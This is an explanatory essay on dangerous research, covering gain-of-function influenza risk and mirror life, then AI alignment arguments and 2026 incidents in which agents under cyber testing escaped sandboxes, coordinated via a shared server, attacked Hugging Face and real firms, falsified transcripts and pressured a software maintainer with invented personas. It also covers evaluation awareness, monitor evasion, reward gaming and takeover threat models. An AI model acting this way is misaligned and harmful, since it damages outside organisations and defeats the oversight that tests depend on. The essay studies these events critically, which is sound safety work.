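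He then lowered his estimate of the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. He assumed that vaccinated and treated workers would shed a hundredth as much virus, that quarantine would reduce their contacts a hundredfold, and that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread at most half as well in people.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
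| Chance that an infection spreads | 1 in 20 to 3 in 5 | Less than 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 |
| Escapes that spread, per laboratory-year | About 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 33 billion |
| Severity of the pandemic | 24–38% of people infected, 1–60% of those killed | Much lower, because the virus is adapted to ferrets and surveys miss mild H5N1 cases |

The two results for an escape differ by a factor of about 40 million. The infection rate accounts for a factor of 2,000 and the chance of spread for a factor of 20,000, so the dispute is mainly about how well the safeguards work.

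*Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) objected that zero recorded infections do not prove a rate near zero. By a common statistical rule, zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are compatible with a rate of up to 3 divided by 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is hardly lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's original 0.2%. Workers often fail to report infections, and high-security laboratories in other countries had also had viral infections. For example, workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the SARS virus in laboratories in 2003 and 2004. In Beijing it spread to people outside the laboratory, one of whom died.

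Fouchier also multiplies the effects of his safeguards as if they failed independently. But antiviral drugs and quarantine both work only if somebody notices the exposure. He credits the drugs with reducing the risk fivefold and quarantine a hundredfold, or 500-fold together. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the two together reduce the risk only about tenfold.

We can apply the formula from Ord and colleagues to Fouchier's estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his argument is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million per laboratory-year, which is 100 times lower than their lowest estimate but over 30,000 times higher than Fouchier's highest. If a pandemic would kill 17 million people, the expected toll is still about 17 deaths a year for each laboratory. Good safeguards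 probably make these experiments much safer than an average from old accident records suggests, but the figure of once in 33 billion years is very weak evidence of how safe they are.

Fouchier also argued that the next pandemic is far more likely to come from nature, since natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later estimated the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of American research at 0.002% to 0.1%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year, compared with a natural rate of about 3%. Nature is therefore probably still the larger source of danger, though only by about fourfold at the top of that range. The benefits of an experiment also have to justify the risk it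 adds, however large the natural risk may be.

### What the experiments were for

In *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues, 2014), scientists in the World Health Organization's influenza network defended the research, arguing that it helps in choosing vaccine viruses and preparing for pandemics. If officials know which genetic changes help a bird virus spread among mammals, they can look for those changes in samples from farms and decide which strains to make vaccines against first. Supporters also valued the proof that H5N1 could become transmissible, because some experts had doubted it.

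Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that a change that makes one strain more dangerous may do nothing in another, so a list of warning signs can mislead. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic influenza strain before the pandemic began. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the ferret experiments, and the two critics could not see that the results had changed those preparations. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the expected benefits had not yet appeared. Since 2024, when H5N1 began spreading among American dairy cattle, virologists have checked samples for known signs of adaptation to mammals, so the general approach has some use. But they learned many of those signs from natural infections and safer experiments.

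Money and laboratory time spent on one study are unavailable for another, so the relevant benefit of a dangerous experiment is what it adds to what the same resources could achieve elsewhere, for instance in research on vaccines that work against many strains. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) compares this standard with the Nuremberg Code for research on human subjects, which permits risk to human life only if the benefits are sufficient and no safer method can provide them. The code was about people who take part in an experiment, but nearly everyone at risk from these pathogen experiments is outside them and cannot refuse.

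This comparison may settle more cases than risk estimates can. Scientists already rank competing experiments when they award grants, but they are far from agreeing on the probability of a pandemic.

### American policy since 2014

The influenza researchers were the first to stop, announcing a 60-day pause in January 2012 on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that they extended the pause and ended it a year after it began.

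In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding for such work to pause voluntarily. Officials identified 18 projects that might be affected. Disease surveillance and vaccine development continued.

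The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual proposals. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the review covered enhanced pathogens that were likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death in people. Only a handful of proposals went through it in the following years. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, a 2023 editorial, says that scientists never resolved the controversy and that COVID-19 revived it. Investigators still disagree about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory.

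In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that called for its replacement. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused such funding in the United States until a new policy was ready. The National Institutes of Health then suspended dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis that many microbiologists did not consider dangerous. The White House missed its 120-day deadline for the new policy, which fell in September 2025.

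A pause like this can stop a risky experiment while people look for a safer one, but if its scope is vague, it also stops useful work. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus and still halted some projects its supporters had not meant to stop. The 2025 order covered far more, so its effect depended heavily on how officials interpreted it.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody can build one yet, and in 2024 researchers thought it was probably at least ten years away. Chemists already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

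In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror life. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had a government grant to work towards a mirror cell, but gave up that goal after looking into the risks with colleagues.

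Their main concern was that a mirror bacterium might go unnoticed by the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. It might then cause lethal infections in many species. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack it, so it could spread through soil and water. Even if doctors could develop antibiotics for some patients, nobody could treat every wild animal and plant.

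The group did not think containment would solve the problem. Engineers could make a bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but that safeguard might fail, or someone might remove it on purpose. Once people knew how to make a weakened mirror bacterium, they would be much closer to making a robust one. The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had relied on weakened bacteria and sealed rooms, whereas this group wanted the work to stop before anyone made a mirror bacterium.

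Some biologists find the danger too speculative. A mirror bacterium might starve because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it, though the group replied that some common nutrients have no handedness. Parts of the immune system might still work against it. Nobody can settle these questions by releasing one, but researchers can study how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

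Other critics worry that useful chemistry will suffer. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against letting fear of a distant organism stop research on mirror molecules. The scientists who issued the warning also wanted to protect that research, so in practice the two sides disagree about where to stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, would help chemists produce drugs, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Scientists who met in Manchester in September 2025 disagreed about whether to build one.

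The case for stopping short of a whole mirror organism is stronger than the case against the ferret experiments. Chemists can pursue most of the expected medical benefits without a living mirror cell, so waiting sacrifices little, and people can lift a ban later if the fear proves mistaken. If the fear is correct, nobody could recall the organism. The argument might still be wrong, since nobody has seen such an organism, but that error would delay some research.

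Support for restraint grew during 2025. Participants at a February meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar urged others not to create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, though neither recommendation is binding. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited mirror life as one reason for moving the Doomsday Clock closer to midnight, and complained that countries had not agreed on a plan for it.

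## Whether lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones

AI researchers have many systems to study that are too weak to do lasting harm, whereas nobody has a mirror bacterium to study. Researchers can test these AI systems, find faults and correct them, as engineers do with other machines. They disagree about whether the corrections will still work in a system strong enough to take over, where people might be unable to fix a mistake. Much of the disagreement is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

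### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the pessimistic case in a 2022 essay on MIRI's website. He argues that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, because a badly aligned system would by then be able to kill everyone. He agrees that they can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems first. If they could also start again after each catastrophe, he thinks they would learn within a hundred years which ideas work. He also expects them to have little time. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can build a system able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do the same.

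His doubts about learning from weaker systems start with how developers train AI. They have to train a system where its mistakes are survivable and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to very different conditions, because they cannot let a dangerous system kill its operators, mark the result as wrong and adjust the system. Some faults may appear only in stronger systems, and others may return after a first correction. One possible fault is that a system looks well aligned in order to deceive its developers. With no other information, someone might guess that about half of all faults first appear before this one and half after it. The later half would then appear only once systems were already able to hide them.

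Nate Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, compares testing an AI system while it is still weak to testing a would-be dictator. Before giving Bob the whole country, people might make him mock dictator of a town and watch what he does. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to convince an AI system that it has a real chance to take over, but they would need a theory of how the system thinks to know whether it was convinced.

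Soares adds that theories often fail when people first use them in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics passed an enormous number of tests but would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. Astronomers had some warning of the theory's limits. They knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit it, but Einstein didn't explain why until 1915.

### Four ways to gain a decisive advantage

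In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to make the claim more exact. He points out that sipping from a new bottle of water is a kind of critical try, because someone killed by poisoned water can't learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is very unlikely. A failure that leaves no chance to learn from it is therefore alarming only if it is also reasonably likely.

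People sometimes get difficult things right the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough, as with the moon landing. Two months before it, American astronauts flew a lander to within about fifteen kilometres of the moon's surface and came back. Carlsmith thinks the main worry about AI is that nobody can practise for it in this way. Someone can accept that there will be a first critical try and still think people can practise for it.

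He ties the first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. He distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Whether people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents | Yes, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
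| Coordination | A group of agents could take over together, and its members are able to coordinate | Harder, because people will probably need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose power if enough agents all seized it within a short time, even without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping agents from communicating does not prevent it |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a longer time | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to notice and stop each attempt |

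Each kind of advantage has its own first critical try, which comes when an AI agent or a set of agents first gains that advantage. People are safe before then because the agents would fail if they tried to take over, but afterwards people's safety depends on the agents not trying.

Carlsmith thinks developers should aim never to let any AI system gain a unilateral advantage. If they succeed, people could survive one badly aligned system and study it. But a bank that faces a superhuman AI hacker may need a superhuman AI defender, and the two together might be able to do what neither could do alone. Developers could respond by monitoring how agents communicate, or by using tools that are not agents. Neither step would help much if a war gave many agents an opportunity at once, or if one agent's attempt encouraged others to join.

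The first critical try may have no clear date. One system might have a 1% chance of succeeding if it tried to take over, and the next a 5% chance. People may also make a critical try without realising it. If they wrongly judge that a system is too weak to take over, their safety depends on its goals. One reader of the essay objected that people might also lose control gradually, without any AI system gaining a decisive advantage, because competition favours organisations that leave more decisions to AI. Restricting what each agent can do would not prevent that.

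### How the design loop can fail

John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that trial and error can fail even without a sudden jump in AI ability or a deceptive system. He imagines a software executive who pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages reach her dashboard and docks their pay when more do. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard looks better, but customers have the same trouble as before, and the product probably gets worse over time because nobody sees the remaining faults.

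Wentworth thinks AI developers do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a system's outputs, and training makes the outputs they approve of more common. This corrects some faults, but it also rewards outputs with faults the judges overlook. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to have grasped the ball. Training had favoured movements that fooled the people watching, even though the system was not capable of planning a deception.

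Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds it works and publishes the plans. It never occurs to him to ask whether people could turn the design into a bomb. Asking an AI system which questions to ask may not help. Wentworth compares the person to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder, which looks to him like a strange ritual. If one AI adviser says the powder will explode and another says it lets people see distant places, the lord does not know enough to tell which is right.

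Feedback can also come too late, as it did with leaded petrol. And developers may improve something easy to measure instead of what they want. Wentworth borrows this point from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gives the example of helping Bob decide how to vote. A campaigner can learn by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it.

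These failures are common, but people can sometimes work around them. The executive could survey her customers without tying the developers' bonuses to the results. The developers would then have no reason to distort the survey, and she could compare it with her dashboard. AI researchers do the same when they keep some tests out of training. This works if those tests measure something close to what people care about, and if the system does not behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

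### Whether iteration works by degrees

Readers of Wentworth's essay objected that he divides the future too neatly into worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. One of them suggested a scale between the two. Human feedback corrects some faults and hides others, but if it helps on balance, it may move people far enough up the scale to survive. Another reader said the problem was irreversible catastrophe in general, and that a sudden jump in ability was only one form of it. Even if progress is slow, when it is competitive, developers still have to succeed within a limited number of attempts. Wentworth agreed with this reader.

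He answered the first reader that ordinary business already provides a great deal of iteration, because customers complain about faults and companies fix them to keep the customers. Extra research on human feedback would therefore matter only if these efforts fell slightly short, which he thought very unlikely. The reader replied that in worlds of moderate difficulty, human feedback might work only because researchers had studied it early, or its failures might show them what to try next.

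Wentworth was almost certain that iteration would fail for AI as capable as people. If he was wrong, he expected ordinary iteration to be enough. A reader pointed out that research might still do the most good in the few worlds where people narrowly succeed or fail. Wentworth doubted this because he thought that doing more of what everybody already does is rarely the best use of effort.

Suppose, for illustration, that aligning a powerful system takes between 1 and 10,000 rounds of correction, with the number equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on. If business provides 50 rounds, the chance of success is about 42%. Doubling the rounds to 100 adds about 7.5 percentage points. Wentworth would be right that the extra rounds seldom decide the outcome, but raising the chance of survival by 7.5 points would justify a great deal of research. However, if each round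 hides as many faults as it fixes, the extra rounds may add nothing.

### What people can learn before the critical try

Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and he shares much of Yudkowsky's fear. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often slides from this to the much stronger claim that developers can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try.

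Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot beforehand. They can build small models of alignment failures, try to correct them, and work on explaining what happens inside a network. He worries more about whether developers will use those lessons, since a company can sell a valuable AI product without solving alignment. Unlike engineers whose bridge has fallen down, developers of a profitable AI system may not be forced to change anything until it's too late. Christiano thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but doesn't make the science much harder.

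He also rejects the idea that good behaviour has to survive one enormous jump in capability. Developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more capable, so each correction only has to carry over to a slightly more capable system. Other critics of Yudkowsky add that general AI systems already exist and are far too weak to overthrow anyone. Developers have therefore had many tries and will have many more, and a system that ended human control would be the last of them.

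This is a good reason to expect useful lessons, but a steady rise in ability can still create a sudden opportunity. A prisoner who tunnels a few centimetres every night cannot escape until the night he reaches the other side. Guards who have watched him behave well for a year have not seen how he behaves when he can escape.

Christiano also answers Yudkowsky's argument about deception, saying that researchers can study deceptive systems while the systems are still weak. He argues that if researchers never solve deception, people lose anyway, and if they do solve it, they can then see the other faults and work on those. But this requires researchers to know when they have solved it, which may be difficult because a system that has stopped deceiving its developers may get the same test results as one that has become better at deceiving them.

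### Whether models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against such behaviour before it acted. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be taking a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased how much the model reasoned about being tested, and more common when they reduced it. They also described an experimental training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

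Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves in 10% of other cases. If it recognises 2% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure about 7.9%, a modest apparent improvement even though the model behaves no better in ordinary use. For recognising tests to explain the whole fall from 13% to 0.4%, o3 would have needed to recognise about 97% of them and behave perfectly in those. The training therefore probably did some good, unless models recognise many more tests than they mention.

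Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found signs that models might recognize when they are being tested. They studied six models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They used 16 pairs of prompts to build a probe, a simple measure of whether a model's internal activity looks more like its response to a real user or to an evaluator. For every model, at the layer where the probe worked best, it ranked a test prompt as more test-like than an ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet even in the model whose answers most often hinted that it was being tested, only about 6% did so, and hardly any said so explicitly.

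The internal signal also predicted poorly which answers would contain such hints, so people who only read what a model writes may miss a lot. But the ordinary prompts came from real conversations and the test prompts from a published set of honesty questions, so the probe may partly detect the style of an exam. A model can register that style without using it to decide how to behave. However, Heidari and colleagues found that pushing the internal activity in the test-like direction made models mention tests more often. They also cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

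If models' awareness of being tested rose predictably with size, researchers could use small models to forecast how far to trust tests of large ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a predictable rise across 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. But the study excluded the Qwen family, whose models did not fit the pattern. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and sampled more sizes within each family. He found that the internal signal of evaluation awareness sometimes weakened as models grew, and that it moved from later layers to earlier ones in two of the families. A detection method developed on a small model might therefore check the wrong layers in a large one.

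The clues that models use to recognise tests also seem to change with scale. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models recognised tests by the format of the prompt, while larger ones often reasoned about the situation. Rewriting prompts to look less like exams may therefore work on a small model and fail on a larger one. Singh and Chaudhary got their best results by combining such rewriting with changes to the model's internal activity, which together altered its behaviour on about 71% of 200 prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 models and concludes that the term "evaluation awareness" groups at least three weakly related traits. Only one of the 15 correlations between different measures of it was statistically significant.

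Most of these models are much smaller than the most capable ones, so the studies are better evidence that simple forecasts fail than of what frontier models will do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that one frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and says most of this evidence comes from tests in which people asked the model to evade the monitors.

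By OpenAI's other measures, Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The corrections may have carried over to the stronger model, or Astra may get caught less often because it is harder to monitor. The first explanation is plausible, since Astra also did better in several tests of its actions on a computer. But OpenAI had also listed staying within its authorised scope among Astra's improvements, and the next model, the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, did not do this reliably. That improvement apparently did not carry over fully, although testing revealed the fault before release.

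### Faults that researchers found and fixed

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides the best recent evidence that corrections can carry over. The researchers chose ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to get round a model's rules. For each fault, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the scores to plan the next attempt. The agents had to improve the model on three to five tests at once without damaging its general abilities. The researchers kept another test hidden from them.

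For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the result on the hidden test. Selected methods still worked when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the models mostly behaved better in longer simulated conversations. But when the agents improved a model on only one test, the improvement did not generalise. This fits Wentworth's warning about measurable substitutes and suggests that using several different measures helps.

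On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, on average across several runs. Methods from six experienced human researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they could test more than 150 ideas, while the humans could not revise theirs after seeing a result. Like the egg-drop experiment, the result is partly evidence for trial and error itself. The agents' best score is also somewhat inflated, since the best of so many noisy results will usually include some luck.

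In a test closer to the real problem, Anthropic then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an earlier study, also used an automated agent to reduce flattery, political bias and some failures to refuse harmful requests.

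All of this suggests that alignment research on weak models can help with stronger ones. But the small models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and a model 4.7 times as large is still small. Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already knew how to measure, while Yudkowsky is most worried about faults that nobody has seen. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive a long period of further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers often carry out. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research sessions, for example by picking out favourable results. A monitor caught these attempts largely because the agents still revealed them in their written reasoning.

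A correction can also fail when the same model is used in a new setting. Anthropic has reported that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A developer who tests agents one at a time could miss this, and Carlsmith's coordination advantage depends on what agents do together.

### Results that would change people's minds

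Christiano's side should become less confident if a correction passed every hidden test in several generations of models and then failed in the next without warning. The evidence against them would be stronger if developers kept finding, in ordinary use, serious misbehaviour that their tests had missed, and found more of it as models improved. A single surprise would be weaker evidence, because people can learn from it if they find the cause and the next model does not repeat the fault.

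Yudkowsky's side should become less confident if researchers could use weaker models to predict the faults of stronger ones. They would have to publish the predictions before anyone trained the stronger models, and be right several times in a row, including about faults that had not appeared before. Corrections that survived long periods of further training should also make Yudkowsky's side less confident.

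To test whether they can find hidden faults, researchers can plant some on purpose. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. If teams kept succeeding with models stronger than their examiners, without relying on what the models wrote about themselves, that would directly answer the worry about deception.

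Even a long run of successes with weaker AI systems would leave some doubt, because it is a guide to the next system only if that system resembles the earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a system capable of taking over would resemble them. Nobody can safely test whether they are right, so Carlsmith's advice to keep any single system from gaining that capability makes sense either way.

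## When testing an AI system is what causes the harm

Researchers who test weak AI models to learn about strong ones usually assume that the testing is harmless. AI companies long assumed something similar about their new models. They expected harm to begin at release, when people outside the company could misuse a model or trust its mistakes, so they focused most of their checks and safeguards on release.

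METR disputed this in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It argued that a company might use a powerful AI agent internally for months, during which the agent could sabotage research, copy itself out of the company's computers or win human supporters. Some of this could happen during training, before the pre-release tests. METR pointed out that people who work with dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the product. It also objected to companies developing such models in secret, because this would put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent.

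In 2026, AI models caused harm outside ordinary use, during tests of how dangerous they were. This was not quite what METR had described. To find out the most a model can do in a cyberattack, testers switch off some of the safeguards that customers get. The model is then more dangerous than the version on sale, and the safety of people outside the test depends on the barriers around it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

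In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran many agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, in sandboxes it intended to isolate from the internet and from one another. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

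Some of the test's tasks had been made impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared server. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

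The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours. But they reasoned that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR's investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. (In July OpenAI (2026) had reported that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions.)

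According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 "workers" that process datasets on Hugging Face's live site. They obtained credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, still unaware of its role, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

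OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same cyber test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of the shared server. The responders shut it down, closed the routes they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the next day agents were back on the internet through a flaw nobody had known about. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

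Containment failed first, but poor visibility was probably the more serious failure. The people on call saw individual alerts, and the leaders handling incidents did not yet know that the agents were working together. Even afterwards, the record was hard to interpret. Agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. Its investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools that they admit were often unreliable.

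### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations.

In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

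In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed on a public site for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

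The models responded differently to evidence that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging because the research model was the newest of the three, but warns that three incidents in different settings are not a controlled comparison.

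The models mistook real use for a test, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. Anthropic saw no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the open internet connection but less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 knew the company was real, and Anthropic itself plans more training to discourage models from going as far as Mythos did.

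Meta reported a breach of this kind as well. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links incidents at all three companies to one testing firm. If several developers rely on the same contractor, one mistake in its set-up can defeat barriers that look independent.

### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its AI agents internet access to find out what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a total of 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

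Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About 21% of the 43 Mythos runs included at least one such action, compared with about 3% of the 35 Sol runs and none of the other 44. These rates are less informative than they look, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts that this agent had left behind.

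In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm, but admits that in several cases such harm was narrowly avoided through someone's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

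In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going outside its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need that instruction.

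AISI's test design had no barrier against harming outsiders, because testers had accepted open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough. No agent broke out of the sandbox. Lowenstein, an American law firm, warns that treating the three cases as one problem will lead people to the wrong remedy. Checking for unintended internet connections would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but not AISI's, where the connection was intended, and probably not OpenAI's, where agents made their own connections.

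### How long it took to tell the people affected

A safe trial also requires somebody to warn outsiders in time for them to limit the damage. The testers did this with very different delays:

| Case | First known intrusion or action | Who noticed, and when | When the tester told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 20 July |
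| Anthropic | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July, but it had reached only two of the three by 30 July |
| AISI | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | Before it published its report on 4 August |
| A researcher testing a security tool | 25 October | WorkOS, the company affected, 30 October | After WorkOS had found the intrusion |

Most of the delay came from OpenAI and Anthropic not knowing what had happened. Once they knew, they told the organisations within days. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either, so an intruder could have used the same weaknesses for months.

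The October case shows that these failures continued after the large developers had publicised theirs. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, an AI tool that a researcher was testing got out of its test environment and took WorkOS customers' names, contact details and parts of their conversations with the company. WorkOS's security was poor, since an old internal application was open to the internet. The researcher came forward, said it was an accident and deleted the data. Nobody has publicly explained how the tool got out.

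OpenAI is still finding older cases. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the company is searching about 50 petabytes of records and considers the Hugging Face incident the most serious so far. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) adds that the figure of 100 counts notices sent by 26 September. The notices cover many kinds of unauthorised activity, so not all of these organisations suffered a break-in.

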